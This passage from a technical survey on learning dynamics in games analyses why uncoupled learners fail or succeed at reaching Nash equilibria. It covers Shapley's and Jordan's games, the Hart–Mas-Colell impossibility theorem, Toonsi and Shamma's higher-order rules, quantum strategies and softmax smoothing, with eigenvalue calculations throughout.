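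With $\alpha = 1$, a player judges each action by a single reward, and in the biased game this noise made WPL stop far from the equilibrium. A rough calculation, not taken from the literature, suggests that the same noise explains its success here. Suppose that WPL's gradient for each action is the action's estimated value minus the player's average estimated value. Near the equilibrium, each estimate is 1 with probability 1/3 and 0 otherwise, and the row player's average movement is

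$$\dot p = -\frac{10}{27}\,p + \frac{14}{27}\,Sq.$$

The first term pulls the player towards equal probabilities with strength 0.37. The second contains the outward push, which is now half of 14/27, or 0.26. The pull is stronger, so the players spiral inwards. With $\alpha = 0.1$ the estimates are less noisy and the pull falls to about 0.09, while the push stays at about 0.25, so the players spiral outwards, as in the experiment. The pull exceeds the push only if $\alpha$ is above roughly 0.6.

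Abdallah and Lesser attribute the failure at low $\alpha$ to out-of-date estimates. These would add to the outward push, but this calculation predicts failure even without delay. With or without delay, WPL pulls strategies towards equal probabilities, which are the equilibrium only because the three actions are symmetric in Shapley's game.

A version with unequal probabilities would separate the two. Suppose that a win with scissors pays 3 and other wins still pay 1. At the equilibrium, each player chooses rock and scissors with probability 3/7 each and paper with probability 1/7. In the same approximation, the average movement of action $a$, before the step that makes the probabilities sum to one, is

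$$\frac{g(a)}{2} + m(a)\left(\frac12 - \pi(a)\right),$$

where $g(a)$ is the true gradient and $m(a)$ is the average absolute size of the estimated one. All the true gradients are zero at the equilibrium, but the second term is much larger for paper than for the other two actions, so players drift towards paper. If both use the same strategy, the drift stops near 0.33 for rock, 0.20 for paper and 0.47 for scissors. Either player could then gain about 0.1 per round by always choosing scissors, on top of an average payoff of about 0.5. WPL players might not settle even there, since this calculation doesn't show whether the resting point is stable.

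Abdallah and Lesser tested WPL on unequal equilibrium probabilities only in the two-by-two biased game, but larger games with such equilibria exist. *On the convergence of fictitious play algorithm in repeated games* (2024) shows complicated fictitious-play paths in a three-by-three game where one player's equilibrium strategy is (0.288, 0.370, 0.342). However, that game would be a weak test of WPL because these probabilities are so close to 1/3.

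A game from laboratory experiments on learning would distinguish the three explanations much better. Cason, Friedman and Hopkins (2009) added a fourth action, called Dumb, to two versions of rock-paper-scissors, one with a stable equilibrium and one with an unstable one. In both versions, the equilibrium probability of Dumb is 1/2. In the unstable version, the theory of cycling predicts that players will stop using Dumb altogether, while equal probabilities would mean using it a quarter of the time.

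### Payoffs along the cycle

In Shapley's game, players who cycle earn more than players at the equilibrium. At the equilibrium they tie in a third of all rounds and earn 1/3 each. On the six-pair cycle they never tie, so their payoffs total 1 instead of 2/3.

Ostrovski and van Strien (2013) prove a result in *Payoff Performance of Fictitious Play* that lets us calculate how the players share that total. In continuous time, a fictitious player's average payoff approaches what its best reply would earn against the opponent's action frequencies. Here that equals the fraction of the time the opponent has played its most frequent action, so each player's average payoff swings between about 0.41 and 0.59, always above 1/3. One player's average is lowest when the other's is highest.

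The result also implies that regret approaches zero in continuous time, so the joint play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria. This guarantee doesn't apply to the players on Ganzfried's tied cycle because they play in discrete rounds. They always switch at the same time, and never get the payoff they expect from their opponent's frequencies.

Ostrovski and van Strien found games in which players who cycle under fictitious play earn less than they would at the equilibrium, though such games seem to be rare. They also proved that any two-player game with a unique, fully mixed equilibrium can be changed into one where fictitious play earns both players more than the equilibrium does, by rescaling each player's payoffs and adding amounts that depend only on the opponent's action. These changes don't affect the best replies or the path of play, so the path alone doesn't determine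 whether the players would be better off at the equilibrium.

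## A three-player game that defeats simple uncoupled learners

In Shapley's game, the learners failed for different reasons, so a better design might still have succeeded. In 2003 Hart and Mas-Colell ruled out a whole class of designs. Their proof uses a three-player game that James Jordan introduced in 1993, in which each player has two actions.

Player 1 wants to choose a different action from player 2, player 2 from player 3, and player 3 from player 1. Each player earns 1 for succeeding and 0 otherwise.

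With only two actions, three players can't all differ from the next one, so in every pure profile somebody earns 0 and would rather switch. The game therefore has no pure equilibrium. If one player used a pure strategy at an equilibrium, the player who wants to differ from that player would have a single best reply, also pure, and so on round the circle until all three strategies were pure. Since that is impossible, all three players must randomise. A player randomises only when indifferent between the two actions, which requires the next player to use each action half the time. In the only equilibrium, each player chooses each action with probability 1/2 and earns 1/2 on average.

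Relabelling player 2's actions turns this into the usual form of three-player matching pennies, where GIGA-WoLF failed to converge in Bowling's experiments.

### Gradient learners and WPL spiral outwards

Let $x_i$ be player $i$'s probability of the first action and $p_i = x_i - 1/2$ its deviation from equilibrium. Player $i$'s gradient is $1 - 2x_{i+1}$, where player 4 means player 1. Gradient learners therefore move according to

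$$\dot p_1 = -2p_2, \qquad \dot p_2 = -2p_3, \qquad \dot p_3 = -2p_1.$$

Applying the game Jacobian three times multiplies every deviation by −8, so each eigenvalue satisfies $\lambda^3 = -8$. The eigenvalues are $-2$ and $1 \pm i\sqrt3$.

A shift that all three players share dies out, because it belongs to the eigenvalue −2. Differences between the players spiral outwards and grow 38-fold per lap. This factor is the same as in Shapley's game because the growing eigenvalues are exactly twice as large here, so the spiral both grows and turns twice as fast. The players also gain by leaving the equilibrium, as in Shapley's game. Two of the three succeed in six of the eight pure profiles, so players who cycle through those six earn a total of 2 per round, compared with 1.5 at equilibrium.

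The weighted policy learner (WPL) converges in matching pennies, but the same calculation shows that it fails here. If $g_i$ is player $i$'s gradient, a WPL player with exact gradients moves according to

$$\dot p_i = \frac{g_i}{2} - |g_i|\,p_i.$$

The last term is a product of two deviations, so it drops out of the linear approximation. The remaining terms are half of the gradient dynamics, with eigenvalues $-1$ and $1/2 \pm i\sqrt3/2$. In matching pennies, the real parts were zero, so the small damping term determined the outcome. Here the linear terms push the players away from the equilibrium, and the damping near it is too weak to stop them.

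Noise helped WPL succeed in Shapley's game by pulling the players towards equal probabilities, but this pull is not strong enough in Jordan's game. If a player judges each action by its latest reward alone, the estimated difference between the actions is 1 or −1 with probability 1/4 each and 0 otherwise. Its mean absolute value is 1/2, so by the approximation used for the biased game the pull has strength 1/2, which only just cancels the outward push. Averaging over more rewards weakens the pull.

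### Why no smooth rule without memory can work

Hart and Mas-Colell's theorem covers every rule of the form $\dot x_i = F_i(x; u_i)$ in which $F_i$ is continuously differentiable. To prove it, they consider a family of games close to Jordan's. Player $i$ now earns $a_i$, a number close to 1, when it uses its first action and the next player uses its second. The other payoffs stay as they were. Player $i$ is indifferent when $a_i(1 - x_{i+1}) = x_{i+1}$, so the unique equilibrium is

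$$x_{i+1} = \frac{a_i}{1 + a_i}.$$

Each player's equilibrium probability thus depends on the payoffs of the player before it, and not on its own. The proof turns this into a contradiction:

1. Suppose that an uncoupled rule converges to equilibrium in every game of the family. The players must then stand still at each of these equilibria.
2. Start from Jordan's game and raise only $a_3$, to 1.1. Player 1's equilibrium probability rises from 1/2 to about 0.524, and the other two stay at 1/2.
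3. Player 1's own payoffs have not changed, so an uncoupled rule moves it in the same way in both games. Since it stands still at (0.524, 1/2, 1/2) in the new game, it must also stand still there in Jordan's game. Repeating this with other values of $a_3$ shows that $F_1(y, 1/2, 1/2) = 0$ for every $y$ near 1/2.
4. The derivative of $F_1$ with respect to $x_1$ is therefore zero at the equilibrium of Jordan's game. The same reasoning applies to players 2 and 3, so all the diagonal entries of the Jacobian of the learning rule are zero.
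5. The eigenvalues sum to the trace, which is zero, so their real parts cannot all be negative.

One more step shows that the equilibrium is usually unstable. If $a_2$ and $a_3$ both change, the equilibrium moves players 3 and 1 but leaves player 2 at 1/2, and player 1's payoffs are still the same. Player 1 must therefore stand still whenever player 2 is at 1/2, wherever players 1 and 3 are. To first order it reacts only to player 2, and the Jacobian has the form

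$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & c & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & d \\ e & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The Jacobian's eigenvalues satisfy $\lambda^3 = cde$. The three cube roots of a nonzero number are 120° apart, so at least one has a positive real part. For gradient learners, $c = d = e = -2$.

Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Xiong explain the proof by noting that a player can't distinguish its own game from nearby ones whose equilibria require it to use a different probability. Its learning rule must therefore let it stay at any of these probabilities, so the rule can't return it to its earlier probability after a disturbance.

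The rule $\dot x_i = 1/2 - x_i$ is uncoupled and reaches the equilibrium of Jordan's game, but it also converges to 1/2 in neighbouring games, where the equilibrium is elsewhere. The theorem therefore rules out only uncoupled rules that succeed in every game of the family. Hart and Mas-Colell show that this holds even when the family is an arbitrarily small neighbourhood of Jordan's game.

### What the theorem assumes

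Earlier impossibility results, beginning with Shapley's, assumed that players adjust in a direction that improves their payoffs in some sense. Hart and Mas-Colell need no such assumption, so making the players less rational would not help. But they do make several others:

- Players move in continuous time, and their rule is smooth and deterministic.
- A player's movement depends only on the current strategies and its own payoff function, so the player has no memory and no clock.
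- The rule must converge from every starting point in every game of the family.
- Near the equilibrium, every eigenvalue must have a negative real part, so that disturbances die out exponentially.

The last condition excludes the case $cde = 0$, where all the eigenvalues are zero and the linear test is inconclusive. It also excludes the slow convergence of WPL in matching pennies. Even without this condition, the theorem would not cover WPL, which is not smooth enough because its weights change abruptly when the gradient changes sign. WPL therefore needed a separate calculation.

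Restricting the family of games can also help uncoupled rules converge. Hart and Mas-Colell note that they do so in two-player zero-sum games, where a player can infer the opponent's payoffs from their own, and in two-player potential games.

They compare their result with a similar one about markets. No general method of adjusting prices reaches a competitive equilibrium if each good's price may respond only to conditions in that good's own market. They also contrast their result with correlated equilibrium, which uncoupled players can reach, and suggest half seriously that there must be some coordination in either the equilibrium concept or the learning process.

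Hart and Mas-Colell (2005) showed in *Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium* that players can get around the theorem by combining random experimentation with some memory. Deterministic players can also get around it by adding only memory.

### Forecasting makes the equilibrium stable

Forecasting payoffs a time $\gamma$ ahead changes each eigenvalue $\lambda = a + ib$ to $\lambda/(1 - \gamma\lambda)$, whose real part has the sign of $a - \gamma(a^2 + b^2)$. In Jordan's game this expression equals $1 - 4\gamma$ for the two growing eigenvalues, so the players spiral inwards if $\gamma$ is above 1/4. At $\gamma = 1/2$, the new eigenvalues are $-1$ and $-1 \pm i\sqrt3$.

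In *Dynamic fictitious play, dynamic gradient play, and distributed convergence to Nash equilibria*, Shamma and Arslan (2005) developed this idea for players who see each other's actions but not each other's payoffs. They showed that convergence is always possible if players can measure rates of change exactly. This works for gradient learners near a fully mixed equilibrium because, by the formula, every nonzero eigenvalue approaches $-1/\gamma$ as $\gamma$ grows. Setting $\gamma = 1$ stabilizes even the two drivers' mixed equilibrium by changing its eigenvalue of 2 to −2.

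Real players have to estimate rates of change from the past, and that takes memory. Toonsi and Shamma (2023), in *Higher-Order Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, describe a simple estimate. Each player keeps a running average $z_i$ of its payoff vector $p_i$ (the expected payoffs of its actions), which follows

$$\dot z_i = \kappa\,(p_i - z_i),$$

and then responds to $p_i + \gamma\kappa\,(p_i - z_i)$ instead of $p_i$. The average lags behind when payoffs rise, so $\kappa(p_i - z_i)$ approximates their rate of change. The larger $\kappa$ is, the faster the average catches up and the better the approximation. With suitable discrete steps, this is the optimistic update.

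When players estimate rates, $\gamma$ must also be below $1/a$, which is 1 in Jordan's game, and the average must be quick enough. With $\gamma = 1/2$, solving the linearised equations shows that $\kappa$ must exceed about 5.5. This corresponds to averaging over the last 0.2 units of time or less, while a lap of the original spiral takes about 3.6 units. Shamma and Arslan worked out when estimated rates are good enough for local convergence, and their simulations converged in both Jordan's game and Shapley's.

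This does not contradict the 2003 theorem, because the players' running averages are now part of the system. At the equilibrium of any nearby game, payoffs are constant, so each running average converges to them and the player's strategy stays fixed, as required. The diagonal entries for the strategies are still zero, but each running average adds a diagonal entry of $-\kappa$. The eigenvalues therefore sum to $-3\kappa$ and can all have negative real parts.

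A single ordinary forecaster, which was enough in matching pennies, fails in Jordan's game. If only player 1 forecasts, even perfectly, it moves according to $\dot p_1 = -2p_2 + 4\gamma p_3$. The diagonal of the Jacobian is still zero, and an eigenvalue with a positive real part remains.

Toonsi and Shamma did stabilise the game by combining two plain gradient learners with a third player that uses more memory. The third player subtracts a slow running average from its payoffs, then estimates how fast the remainder is changing. In simulations with this player, the group still reached equilibrium after random changes to every payoff, with standard deviations of 0.3 and 0.5.

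It failed in a game where the three players also earned 0.88, 0.43 and 0.75, respectively, for matching. These payments leave the equilibrium at one half but weaken the incentive to differ, reducing the product of the three gradient coefficients to less than 2% of its original size. According to the linearised equations, success requires a product at least about a quarter of the original size.

### Every regular equilibrium has some rule that learns it

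Researchers call a learning rule "higher-order" if it has such extra memory. Toonsi and Shamma (2026), in *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, proved that for any regular, fully mixed equilibrium of any finite game, some higher-order uncoupled rule brings players back to it at an exponential rate if they start close enough. An equilibrium is regular if the game Jacobian is invertible once one redundant probability per player is left out. This also makes the equilibrium isolated, meaning that no others lie arbitrarily close to it. Almost every fully mixed equilibrium is regular.

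In their construction, players use the replicator dynamics but respond to corrected payoffs $p_i + \phi_i$. If $p_i$ lists the payoffs relative to their average over the player's actions, the correction comes from

$$\dot v_i = p_i - v_i, \qquad \dot\xi_i = E_i\xi_i + F_i(p_i - v_i), \qquad \phi_i = G_i\xi_i + H_i(p_i - v_i).$$

Here $v_i$ is a running average of $p_i$, so $p_i - v_i$ goes to zero when payoffs stop changing. Every Nash equilibrium therefore remains a rest point. The vector $\xi_i$ is additional memory, and the fixed matrices $E_i$, $F_i$, $G_i$ and $H_i$ determine what it stores and how it affects the player.

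Finding suitable matrices is a problem in decentralised control, in which several controllers steer one system and each observes only part of it. In 1990, engineers established the exact condition under which such controllers exist, and Toonsi and Shamma showed that every regular fully mixed equilibrium meets it. Their result also covers gradient learners, and groups in which some players use gradients and others use the replicator dynamics.

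The same matrices also work in all games with sufficiently similar payoffs. Since Hart and Mas-Colell's impossibility result holds even in arbitrarily small neighbourhoods, the ban on memory in their theorem matters.

However, although no player needs to know the others' payoffs while learning, the matrices in the proof are chosen for a particular game using the whole Jacobian. Toonsi and Shamma (2023) acknowledge that an existence result of this kind does not show players how to construct their own rules. The guarantee is also local, so it does not cover players who start far from the equilibrium.

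### No single rule learns them all

Changing the stakes in Jordan's game is enough to defeat a rule designed for it. Suppose that player 1's payoffs are multiplied by $\mu$. This changes neither its best replies nor the equilibrium, but the eigenvalues now satisfy $\lambda^3 = -8\mu$, so all of them grow or shrink in proportion to $\mu^{1/3}$. A forecast of length $\gamma$ then works only if

$$\frac14 < \gamma\,\mu^{1/3} < 1.$$

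With $\gamma = 1/2$ and very fast averages, the players converge if $\mu$ is between 1/8 and 8. Toonsi and Shamma simulated this forecast with a slower average, equivalent to $\kappa = 10$, and the players converged at $\mu = 1$ but not at 0.1 or 5. From a plot of the eigenvalues, Toonsi and Shamma put the limits on $\mu$ at 0.113 and about 3, but solving the equations gives about 0.13 and 2.6.

They proved that any gradient rule with linear memory that is exponentially stable in Jordan's game likewise becomes unstable for some other value of $\mu$. The argument resembles the last step of the 2003 proof. At $\mu = 0$, player 1 ignores player 2, which breaks the circle, and at least three eigenvalues are zero. When $\mu$ rises slightly, these eigenvalues leave zero in evenly spaced directions, and at least one gains a positive real part.

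A player who knows its own payoff table could avoid this trap by first rescaling its payoffs to a standard range. The players in these papers can't, because their rules respond to payoffs as they arrive and don't use a payoff table.

The 2026 paper extends the result to nonlinear rules, using two games with four players. In one game, the players form a circle, and each player's payoff depends on the next player's action. In the other, player 1 plays against player 4, and player 2 against player 3. Each player's payoff table and the fully mixed equilibrium are the same in both games, so only the opponents of players 1 and 3 change.

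Toonsi and Shamma proved that no smooth learning rule can be exponentially stable at this equilibrium in both games. Near the equilibrium, each player responds to its payoffs in the same way in both games. The two Jacobians, including the memory variables, therefore contain the same blocks, with those for players 2 and 4 partly exchanged. When each player has an even number of actions, this exchange amounts to an odd number of column swaps, which reverses the sign of the determinant. But two stable systems of the same size must have determinants of the same sign, so the equilibrium can be stable in at most one of the games.

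In any such pair, one of the games must have other equilibria. By a standard index theorem, if a game's only equilibrium is regular and fully mixed, then $-J$ has a positive determinant, where $J$ is the game Jacobian without memory. The column swaps also reverse the sign of this determinant, so the condition cannot hold in both games. In Toonsi and Shamma's four-action example, the game with two pairs has two further equilibria. The result on changed stakes is therefore more relevant to players who face only games with a single equilibrium, though it covers a narrower set of rules.

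### Coordination games need unstable memory

The existence theorem covers every regular fully mixed equilibrium, including that of the two drivers, so some uncoupled rule leads them to it. However, at least one driver's memory must be internally unstable, meaning its contents can grow without limit even while that driver's payoffs are constant.

To see why, look for a disturbance in which both deviations grow like $e^{st}$. A linear memory multiplies the changes in player $i$'s payoffs by some factor $1 + K_i(s)$. Constant payoffs receive no correction, so $K_i(0) = 0$. For two gradient learners, such a disturbance exists if

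$$s^2 - 4\,\big(1 + K_1(s)\big)\big(1 + K_2(s)\big) = 0.$$

The left-hand side is −4 at $s = 0$ and positive when $s$ is very large. If both memories are stable, it changes continuously in between, so it equals zero at some positive $s$, and the drivers have a disturbance that grows exponentially. If a memory is unstable, $K_i$ becomes infinite at some positive $s$, and the left-hand side can jump from negative to positive without passing through zero.

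Toonsi and Shamma derive this from the parity interlacing principle, a theorem in control theory. In Jordan's game the corresponding expression is positive at both ends, so stable memory can work there, as the forecasting players show.

In a coordination game from the 2026 paper, player 1 has an unstable memory and player 2 has a stable one. Both start with a probability of 0.75 on the same action and converge to 1/2. But when player 1 faces constant payoffs of 1 for its first action and 0 for its second, it ends up always choosing the second, which is the worse action.

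To exclude such learners, Toonsi and Shamma propose an *asymptotic best-response* condition. If a player's payoff vector $p_i(t)$ approaches a constant vector $\bar p$, its strategy must satisfy

$$x_i(t) \cdot p_i(t) \to \max_a \bar p_a.$$

The condition requires a player to learn to do as well as possible once its environment settles down. If all actions are equally good in the limit, the player may do anything, and its strategy need not settle. Gradient play, the replicator dynamics and fictitious play all meet the condition. They still meet it with a stable linear memory added, provided its corrections vanish when payoffs are constant.

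Stable memory is enough to learn the isolated fully mixed equilibria of zero-sum games and of two-player games strategically equivalent to them. For games where payoffs come from pairwise interactions, Toonsi and Shamma also sketch a proof that gradient learners with stable memory still return to strict equilibria after small disturbances.

The conclusion about coordination games depends on the number of actions. Toonsi and Shamma give a three-action coordination game with seven equilibria, three of them strict. At the fully mixed one, the eigenvalues of gradient play are about $\pm 1.17 \pm 0.20i$. Because these are not real, ordinary forecasting can stabilise the equilibrium, though only from a small region around it. The two limits given earlier also restrict $\gamma$ to a narrow range, between about 0.83 and 0.85.

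The 2023 paper leaves open whether unstable memory is ever necessary in a game whose only equilibrium is mixed. The argument about the drivers cannot provide an example because it requires the expression to be negative at $s = 0$. The expression there equals the determinant of $-J$, which is positive by the index theorem when the equilibrium is unique and fully mixed.

### Players who see only their own rewards

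The results so far assume that each player observes the expected payoff of each of its actions. Toonsi and Shamma's 2026 paper extends these results to players who see only the reward of the action they took and know nothing about the game, not even their own payoff tables.

These players follow a discrete-time version of the replicator dynamics. After each round, a player moves its strategy towards the action it just took, by an amount proportional to the reward. Rewards must be positive, which adding a constant can ensure. To update its memory, the player divides the reward by the probability of the action taken, as in the log-barrier method. Step sizes shrink like $1/t$, and every action keeps a small minimum probability.

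With steps this small, the noise averages out and the players approximately follow the continuous-time equations. Toonsi and Shamma proved that for every regular fully mixed equilibrium, some rule of this kind converges to it with positive probability. If the rule needs unstable memory, the players also damp the memory when its values grow large and add random noise, so that it stays bounded but can still return to zero.

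This contrasts with Giannou and colleagues' result for follow-the-regularised-leader, where mixed equilibria are unstable for players who see only their rewards. But "positive probability" is a weak guarantee, because the theorem gives no lower limit on that probability and no speed of convergence. The matrices also still have to suit the game.

### Quantum strategies

In November 2026, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Xiong asked whether these limits change when players use quantum states as strategies. They first rebuilt Jordan's game with qubits, the basic units of quantum information. The state of a qubit corresponds to a point $r_i$ in a three-dimensional ball, and an ordinary mixed strategy is a point on one diameter of it. Player $i$ earns

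$$r_i \cdot (\theta_i - r_{i+1}),$$

where $\theta_i$ is a small vector that plays the part of $a_i$. In the unique equilibrium, each player uses the previous player's vector, $r_i = \theta_{i-1}$.

The 2003 proof applies almost unchanged. Each player's own derivative is now a three-by-three block of zeros instead of a single zero, so the trace of the Jacobian is still zero. No smooth uncoupled rule without memory can work for every game in the family, even if players know one another's complete states. For gradient learners, the eigenvalues are $-1$ and $1/2 \pm i\sqrt3/2$, each three times.

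The rest of the paper concerns a different obstacle. Two players, Alice and Bob, receive physical copies of each other's states instead of descriptions, and can change their own states only by operations that quantum mechanics allows. Bob has a dominant strategy, and Alice's best reply is a mirror image of his state, which no physical device can produce from an unknown state. In a family of four such games, any fixed memoryless rule that keeps Alice at the equilibrium in all four never changes her strategy.

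Two bits of ordinary memory are enough to solve this family. Alice stores a guess about which of the four states Bob is using, tests it on each new copy, and makes another guess if it fails. A correct guess always passes, and a wrong one eventually fails. However, no finite memory is enough if Bob's dominant strategy can be any pure qubit state and he keeps using that strategy once he has reached it.

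The equilibria of these games are pure, and with ordinary strategies Alice could observe Bob's action and reply to it. The new limits on memory therefore come from quantum mechanics and do not apply to learners in ordinary matrix games.

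## Matching pennies with unequal stakes and smoothed learners

Learners can get around Hart and Mas-Colell's impossibility theorem by using memory or by accepting a slightly inaccurate equilibrium. A version of matching pennies shows the drawback of the second approach. The row player earns 2 for matching on the first action and 1 for matching on the second, and the column player earns 1 for any mismatch.

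| | Column: first | Column: second |
|---|---|---|
| Row: first | 2, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Row: second | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

If $x$ and $y$ are the row and column players' probabilities of the first action, their payoff gradients are $3y - 1$ and $1 - 2x$. The only equilibrium is $x = 1/2$ and $y = 1/3$. As in the tram game, the row player's higher stake changes only the column player's probability. The payoffs total 2 in one cell and 1 in the others, so the game is not zero-sum. The eigenvalues of the game Jacobian are $\pm i\sqrt 6$, so plain gradient learners circle the equilibrium.

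### Softmax replies

A smoothed learner replaces the exact best reply with a random one that favours better actions. The usual formula is the softmax, or logit, rule. If action $a$ currently has expected payoff $v_a$, the player's reply gives it the probability

$$\Phi_a = \frac{e^{v_a/\beta}}{\sum_b e^{v_b/\beta}}.$$

An action whose current payoff is $\beta$ higher than another's is therefore $e \approx 2.7$ times as likely. This rule resembles multiplicative weights, except that the exponent contains current payoffs instead of totals since the first round.

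Hofbauer and Hopkins (2004), in *Learning in Perturbed Asymmetric Games*, give two interpretations of smoothing. The player may choose the best action after small random shocks to its payoffs, or its payoff may be reduced when it uses strategies that are hard to carry out, such as playing an action once in a thousand rounds. They also note that multiplying a player's payoffs by ten has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by ten. The effect of a given $\beta$ therefore depends on the scale of the payoffs.

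So and Ma study players who move a fraction $\eta$ of the way to this reply in every round:

$$x(t) = (1-\eta)\,x(t-1) + \eta\,\Phi\big(x(t-1)\big).$$

$x$ can also represent the average behaviour of a large population in which a fraction $\eta$ of the players reconsiders each round. The rule is uncoupled because a player needs only its own payoffs and the others' current strategies.

The players rest where each strategy is the softmax reply to the other. Economists call such a profile a logit equilibrium, the best-known kind of quantal response equilibrium. In this game it solves

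$$x = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(3y-1)/\beta}}, \qquad y = \frac{1}{1 + e^{(2x-1)/\beta}}.$$

The solution is about (0.60, 0.40) at $\beta = 0.5$ and (0.53, 0.34) at $\beta = 0.1$. It differs from the Nash equilibrium because an indifferent softmax player uses both actions equally often. The column player uses its first action a third of the time only if its second action's expected payoff is higher by $\beta\ln 2$, which requires $x$ to be about $1/2 + 0.35\beta$. For the row player to choose that $x$, $y$ must be slightly above 1/3, by an amount proportional to $\beta^2$. In matching pennies, the tricky game and Shapley's game, the Nash equilibrium gives each player's actions equal probability, so this bias disappears.

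With the entropy penalty, nobody at a logit equilibrium can gain more than $\beta\ln k$ by deviating, where $k$ is the player's number of actions. The actual gains here are smaller:

| $\beta$ | Rest point | Largest gain from deviating | Step size $\eta$ must be below | Rounds to cut a small error tenfold, at the best $\eta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (0.600, 0.401) | 0.08 | 0.84 | 9 |
| 0.1 | (0.534, 0.338) | 0.02 | 0.058 | 160 |
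| 0.01 | (0.503, 0.333) | 0.002 | 0.0006 | 15,000 |

### The local test

The last two columns of the table come from linearising the rule. So and Ma show that the derivative of the smoothed reply is $\frac1\beta H^{-1}J$, where $J$ is the game Jacobian and $H$ contains the second derivatives of the players' penalties. For softmax players with two actions, $H^{-1}$ multiplies the first row of $J$ by $x(1-x)$ and the second by $y(1-y)$. In continuous time the players move at the rate $\Phi(x) - x$, so an eigenvalue $\mu$ of the rescaled Jacobian $H^{-1}J$ becomes

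$$-1 + \frac{\mu}{\beta}.$$

The −1 appears because players keep discarding part of their old strategy. It makes the trace nonzero, so the trace no longer rules out convergence. This doesn't contradict the 2003 theorem. Its proof requires players to stop changing their strategies at the exact equilibrium of every nearby game, and softmax players don't meet that condition.

If $\mu$ is imaginary, the real part is −1 for every $\beta$, so any amount of smoothing turns the circles into an inward spiral. In the game with unequal stakes, $\mu$ is about $\pm 0.58i$, which gives $-1 \pm 5.8i$ at $\beta = 0.1$. The players complete almost a full lap while their distance from the rest point falls by a factor of $e$.

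Separate steps bring back the outward drift of plain gradient ascent. A step multiplies each component of the disturbance by $1 - \eta + \eta\mu/\beta$, so if $\mu = \pm i\omega$, the players converge only if

$$\eta < \frac{2}{1 + \omega^2/\beta^2}.$$

For small $\beta$ the limit falls like $\beta^2$. Making the bias ten times smaller therefore takes about a hundred times as many rounds.

If $\mu$ has a positive real part, the players need enough smoothing to overcome it. The two drivers' rescaled eigenvalues are $\pm 1/2$, so softmax drivers stay at their mixed equilibrium only if $\beta$ is above 1/2. At $\beta = 1/2$, a driver who is certain that the other will keep left still keeps right 12% of the time.

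In the battle of the sexes, the logit equilibrium near the mixed one becomes stable only at a $\beta$ of about 0.73. At that point, each friend chooses their favourite event 58% of the time, instead of two thirds as in the mixed equilibrium. Enough smoothing therefore makes the players settle, but it also shifts where they settle.

### Shapley's game above and below the threshold

Gradient learners spiral outwards in Shapley's game because the largest real part of their eigenvalues is 1/2. At equal probabilities, softmax multiplies the eigenvalues by 1/3, so the largest real part of $\mu$ is 1/6. Softmax learners that start close enough to the equilibrium settle there if $\beta$ exceeds 1/6 and spiral away if $\beta$ is smaller.

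The threshold, $\beta = 1/6$, is low enough that a player who is certain that the opponent will choose scissors chooses rock 99.5% of the time. Near the equilibrium, though, the actions' payoffs are almost equal, so the player reacts weakly at the same $\beta$. The same test gives a threshold of 1/4 in Jordan's three-player game. Both games have symmetric equilibria, so the players reach the exact equilibrium probabilities.

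Softmax players lose this advantage in the version of Shapley's game where a win with scissors pays 3. Its equilibrium probabilities for rock, paper and scissors are 3/7, 1/7 and 3/7. Solving for the logit equilibrium and applying the test, which nobody seems to have published for this game, gives a threshold of about 0.25. At that threshold, the softmax players settle near 0.34, 0.19 and 0.48, where either could gain about 0.07 per round by always choosing scissors. The weighted policy learner's average movement stops close to the same point. In games with unequal equilibrium probabilities, stabilizing either method also moves its resting point away from the equilibrium.

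### Uniform stability

The local test depends on the penalty as well as the game, and an uncoupled player doesn't know what penalty the others use. So and Ma therefore use a stronger condition, calling an equilibrium *uniformly stable* if all eigenvalues of $H^{-1}J$ are imaginary for every positive-definite $H$ that has one block per player and zeros elsewhere. The property is pointwise if it holds at the equilibrium and local if it holds throughout a neighbourhood. With two players, the pointwise and local versions are equivalent because $J$ is the same at every profile.

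The game with unequal stakes passes the test because multiplying the players' rows of $J$ by any positive factors $h_1$ and $h_2$ gives purely imaginary eigenvalues, with $\mu^2 = -6h_1h_2$. The same reasoning applies to every two-by-two game with circling learners.

So and Ma's convergence theorem concerns a game with a unique equilibrium that is locally uniformly stable. Let $W$ be an upper bound on the size of the eigenvalues of $H^{-1}J$. For any smooth, strictly convex penalty and any small enough $\beta$, players who start close enough to the smoothed equilibrium approach it if

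$$\eta \le \frac12\,\frac{\beta^2}{\beta^2 + W^2},$$

and their distance from it shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-\eta t/2}$, up to a constant. At $\beta = 0.1$ in the game with unequal stakes, the bound is about 0.0145, a quarter of the largest workable step.

The number of rounds needed grows like $1/\beta^2$, up to logarithmic factors, and the possible gain from deviating shrinks like $\beta$, which gives the rate of $T^{-1/2}$ after $T$ rounds. To achieve this rate, players have to choose $\beta$ to suit $T$, because with a fixed $\beta$ they stop at the logit equilibrium. In one informal summary, So and Ma call the convergence global, but their theorem covers only starting points within a radius that depends on $\beta$.

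The result extends to equilibria with unused actions, provided that each unused action earns strictly less than the ones in use. Softmax players still choose these actions, but with a probability that shrinks exponentially in $1/\beta$, which is too small to destabilize the rest.

The converse is weaker. If a fully mixed equilibrium is not pointwise uniformly stable, then for *some* choice of penalties the nearby smoothed equilibria are unstable once $\beta$ is small, whatever $\eta$ the players use. So and Ma expect this to hold for almost all penalties, but a calculation for Shapley's game suggests otherwise.

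Suppose the column player uses softmax, and the row player's penalty makes it respond 16 times as strongly to the payoff gap between rock and paper as to the gap between scissors and the other two. All the eigenvalues of $H^{-1}J$ are then imaginary, and they stay imaginary if the penalties change a little. With small enough steps, these players can settle at the equilibrium for every $\beta$. A ratio of 14 is just enough. This agrees with earlier work by Ellison and Fudenberg, which Hofbauer and Hopkins describe. In a large share of randomly drawn three-by-three games with mixed equilibria, some form of smoothing made the equilibrium stable. But there is no reason to expect a penalty chosen for one game to suit another.

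### Which two-player games qualify

Hofbauer and Hopkins had settled the two-player case two decades earlier. They call a game a *rescaled zero-sum game* if it becomes zero-sum after multiplying each player's payoffs by a positive constant and adding amounts that depend only on the opponent's action. They prove that a mixed equilibrium is asymptotically stable under all smoothed best-reply dynamics if and only if the game belongs to this class.

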